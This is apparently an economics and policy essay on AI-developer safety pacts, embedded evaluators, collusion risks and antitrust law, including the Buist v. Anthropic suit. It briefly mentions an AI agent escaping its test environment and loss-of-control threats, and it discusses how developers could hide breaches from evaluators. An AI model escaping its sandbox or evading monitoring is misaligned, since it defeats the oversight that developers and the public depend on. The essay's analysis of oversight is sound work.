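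The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that US President Donald Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules. On 29 September, however, he signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia. The companies promise four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. They will also meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers limits the pace of development. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did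 not sign.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a general rule on pace. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones, and the law could also block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

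Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. It has also delayed the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. These transfers are useful evidence because a company that slowed down only to save money would have no reason to make them.

### Who has which role

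The roles in the theory depend on which version of the proposal comes into force.

| Role | Pact among developers | White House accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The developers together | Each company, for its own controls | The government |
| Participants | Companies that join | The six signatories | Companies the law covers |
| Supervisor | Embedded evaluators | Internal team and external auditor | Embedded evaluators, and public or licensed testers |
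| Main cost of a breach | Rivals stop cooperating | Loss of reputation | A possible block on training or use |

Subscribers, smaller companies and everyone an accident could harm are outsiders in all three versions, but their interests differ. Subscribers lose something when a better model is delayed, while people who never use AI may gain safety and lose nothing. A government that counts outsiders' payoffs has to weigh these groups against each other. A pact among developers protects outsiders only through the developers' own values and their fear of lawsuits or new laws.

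The models can help identify where a side deal would be profitable and how the parties might sustain it. The applications below are inferences from the models, not findings that any of these companies has colluded.

### What a side deal could cover

Release dates are closest to the official subject, because companies that discuss how long to test a model will learn roughly when their rivals can launch. They could then take turns launching, so that each had a few months without a new competing product. A safety rule needs a minimum testing time, which companies can follow without knowing each other's release schedules.

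No safety measure in Amodei's plan requires companies to discuss subscription prices. The plan could still affect prices without any such discussion, because a company has less reason to cut its price when its rivals have no new model to offer.

A deal on access could decide who may use the most capable models. If a model can attack computer systems, withholding it from the public may be a sensible precaution. The same restriction could also keep the model from firms that want to build competing products, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which purpose the restriction served.

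Companies could also use common standards to keep newcomers out, for example by requiring tests that only a large firm can afford. The accord's meetings matter here because its text allows its measures to become law later, so a standard that six companies wrote for themselves could bind companies that had no part in writing it.

Rivals can easily observe prices and public releases, so a cartel that fixed them would not need embedded evaluators. It is much harder for a rival to see how much computing power a training run used, when it ended and how a company uses a model internally. Evaluators who can check these facts make an agreement on pace easier to enforce, whether the companies want time for safety work or to spend less on competing. Checking how the companies use the time would help to distinguish these motives.

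An evaluator who works inside several companies could also become the hub of a hub-and-spoke arrangement like those Britain's competition authority describes. The evaluator would know when each company expected to finish training, and even a vague remark about one company's schedule could help another time its own work. The risk is lower if the evaluator reports to a public authority and tells rivals only whether a company has kept its promises.

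### What an evaluator's silence would be worth

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company would therefore presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which is how Gujarat's plants obtained lenient audits. Under Amodei's proposed law, public agencies or licensed private testers would carry out the compulsory tests. A licence gives the government some hold over a tester, but Gujarat's auditors were licensed too. Licensing may matter less than who assigns the tester, who pays them and who repeats a sample of their work.

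The sums at stake could be far larger than in a pollution audit. Suppose, for illustration, that using a new model a day earlier is worth $5 million to its developer. If the law requires a 60-day wait and the developer secretly starts after 14 days, it gains 46 days, worth $230 million. If half of any bribe is lost in transfer, the rule for supervisor rewards calls for paying the evaluator $115 million for proof of the breach, which is more than any public body is likely to offer.

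A developer could also bribe the evaluator without cash, by renewing his contract, giving him better access or hinting at a well-paid job. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill for access may soften a report without any offer. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that companies have so far not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Some limits on access make leaks between rivals less likely, but they also make it easier for a company to hide a breach from the evaluator, in which case it has no need to bribe him.

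Competition between the developers helps the evaluator when one company cheats, because its rivals want to know and have their own reasons to support an evaluator who speaks up. But if all the companies have secretly agreed to shorten the wait, none of them wants the report published. An evaluator who answers only to the companies would then have no support, and the public would have to rely on a regulator or a whistleblower among the staff.

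### Whether companies could withdraw safety cooperation

The threat described earlier, that rivals will stop taking care if one of them cuts its price, works only if companies can withdraw their safety cooperation. Three kinds of cooperation in the 2026 proposals differ in whether a company can withdraw them.

If members of a voluntary group shared warnings about attacks and dangerous behaviour only with each other, they could easily withhold them from a single company, such as one that had started a price war. That company's customers, and anyone its systems might harm, would then be less safe.

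Limits on pace could also be used to deter price cuts if they rest on a pact. If one company launches early, the others have a reason to speed up, and they could respond to a price cut by speeding up too. This would be the same kind of pooled punishment that sustained the three developers' cartel.

Expelling embedded evaluators is a less useful threat. Anthropic did not make its commitment conditional on what its rivals do, and a company that expelled its evaluators because a rival had cut prices would mainly damage its own reputation. If Amodei's proposed law made it illegal to skip the wait of 60 to 90 days, no company could lawfully skip it as a punishment. A large enough fine or block would remove the threat, as the fine on neglect did in the repeated game.

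Amodei does not rely on voluntary restraint. InfoCom reports that he argues a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. His first reason for slowing down, that AI may soon build better AI with little human help, also gives grounds to doubt voluntary restraint. If that happens, a company may expect a small lead to become permanent. It would then have little to gain from its rivals' future cooperation, and a pact held together by the prospect of that cooperation would fail when the stakes were highest.

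### Sharing warnings and agreeing on pace

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts can apply it in two ways, according to Holland & Knight. Some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain restrictions on output, are illegal per se, so a court does not consider their effects or accept a good motive as an excuse. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

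The classification could decide the case. A promise by rivals to slow down collectively looks like a restriction on output, according to Holland & Knight, while a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, looks very different. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition, when the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

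Economics supports a similar distinction between sharing safety information and agreeing on pace. A company that learns from a rival how an agent escaped from its test environment can protect its own systems at lower cost, and it remains as free as before to launch products and cut prices. An agreement on pace, by contrast, works by limiting what each company does.

According to Asianet Newsable, Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption only for sharing warnings about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. A source told Bloomberg that Congress had added the proposal to an annual defence bill. The exemption would not cover agreements to limit computing power or set a release date.

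Joint testing is similar to sharing warnings. An article in Lawfare suggests that companies could develop standard tests together and attack each other's models to find weaknesses, while still competing on their particular strengths.

Other schemes are harder to classify. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it and notify other developers, who would then pause work on similar models until someone finds a remedy. Another article in Lawfare finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each company decides alone whether to pause in response to public pressure, the risk is low, because a violation of Section 1 requires an agreement.

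Even the notice in such a scheme carries commercial information, because rivals learn from it what a company's newest model can do and that its launch will be late. A notice that described the danger but left out the timetable would provide most of the safety benefit and give less help to a cartel.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a proposed class action in the Northern District of California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they claim that a slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money. They are seeking triple damages and an injunction.

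*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs build their case from public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver, and Altman's refusal to wait for one, as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

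The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, but they object to who decides. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, they call the proposal a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. This is close to the theoretical objection to a mechanism whose participants are also its principal.

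CBS News reported that the four companies did not immediately respond to its request for comment, but their earlier public statements suggest some answers. Anthropic adopted its evaluators alone, Musk's three words describe no policy, and Lehane said that the talks among the three companies concerned safety. Publicly agreeing with an opinion is also not a promise to act on it. But rivals in a repeated game can sustain an understanding without a signed contract, so the absence of one does not settle the matter in the companies' favour.

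The inference from the request for a waiver seems weaker. A company that wants to comply may ask for permission because it doesn't know what the law allows. If courts treated such requests as signs of guilt, companies would have a reason to hold the same conversations without asking.

A lawsuit lets some outsiders challenge an agreement, but mainly on behalf of the class the plaintiffs represent. Suppose the three developers in the running example agree to slow development for safety. The agreement still brings the developers 15 and the public 18 in safety, but subscribers lose 10 because they wait longer for better products. The public as a whole gains 8. But losing a lawsuit would cost the developers 30 in triple damages, so they would abandon the agreement if they thought their chance of losing was above one in two.

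Actual damages of 10 would not stop them. Even if they were certain to lose, they could compensate the subscribers in full and keep 5. But lower damages weaken the deterrent against a pure cartel such as the price agreement, which brings the developers 6 and costs customers 10. Triple damages deter it if the chance of losing is above one in five, while actual damages deter it only above three in five. Unlike damages, an injunction would end the agreement whatever its benefits.

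### The waiver and the companies outside it

Supporters of a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from antitrust claims, can argue that antitrust risk deters useful agreements. Even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and a cautious lawyer may advise against a safety meeting that a court would have allowed. Holland & Knight consider existing protections, such as the law on joint research ventures, only partial. Official guidance on which conversations are permitted would reduce the uncertainty without changing the law, but it might not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

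A waiver could also help a safety agreement hold. If it made a specific agreement on pace lawful, companies could write a binding contract with fixed penalties for a breach, while courts would still not enforce an agreement on prices. This difference protects customers only if the waiver names what it covers. A waiver for "safety conversations" in general would let colluders describe many other subjects as safety.

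*Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies are skeptical of the waiver and ask whether it would strengthen the largest companies. *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in Blaze Media, argues that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than newcomers can. It also recalls that in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 over fears that now look exaggerated. The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of danger than a forecast would be, but it does not by itself show that rivals should set the pace of development together.

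In a reply on X, archived by The Code, someone writing from Anthropic's side says that the company tries to make proposals that slow leading developers and favour smaller ones. The main example given is SB 53, a California law that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Lighter tests for models behind the frontier would have a similar effect.

Such exemptions address the complaint about compliance costs, but the form of any limit on pace also matters. Suppose the leading company trains its models with 100 units of computing power and a challenger uses 40. If a rule lets everyone grow by 20 per cent a year, the leader reaches 120 and the challenger 48, so the gap widens from 60 units to 72. Capping every company at 120 units would restrict the leader just as much that year but would still allow the challenger to catch up.
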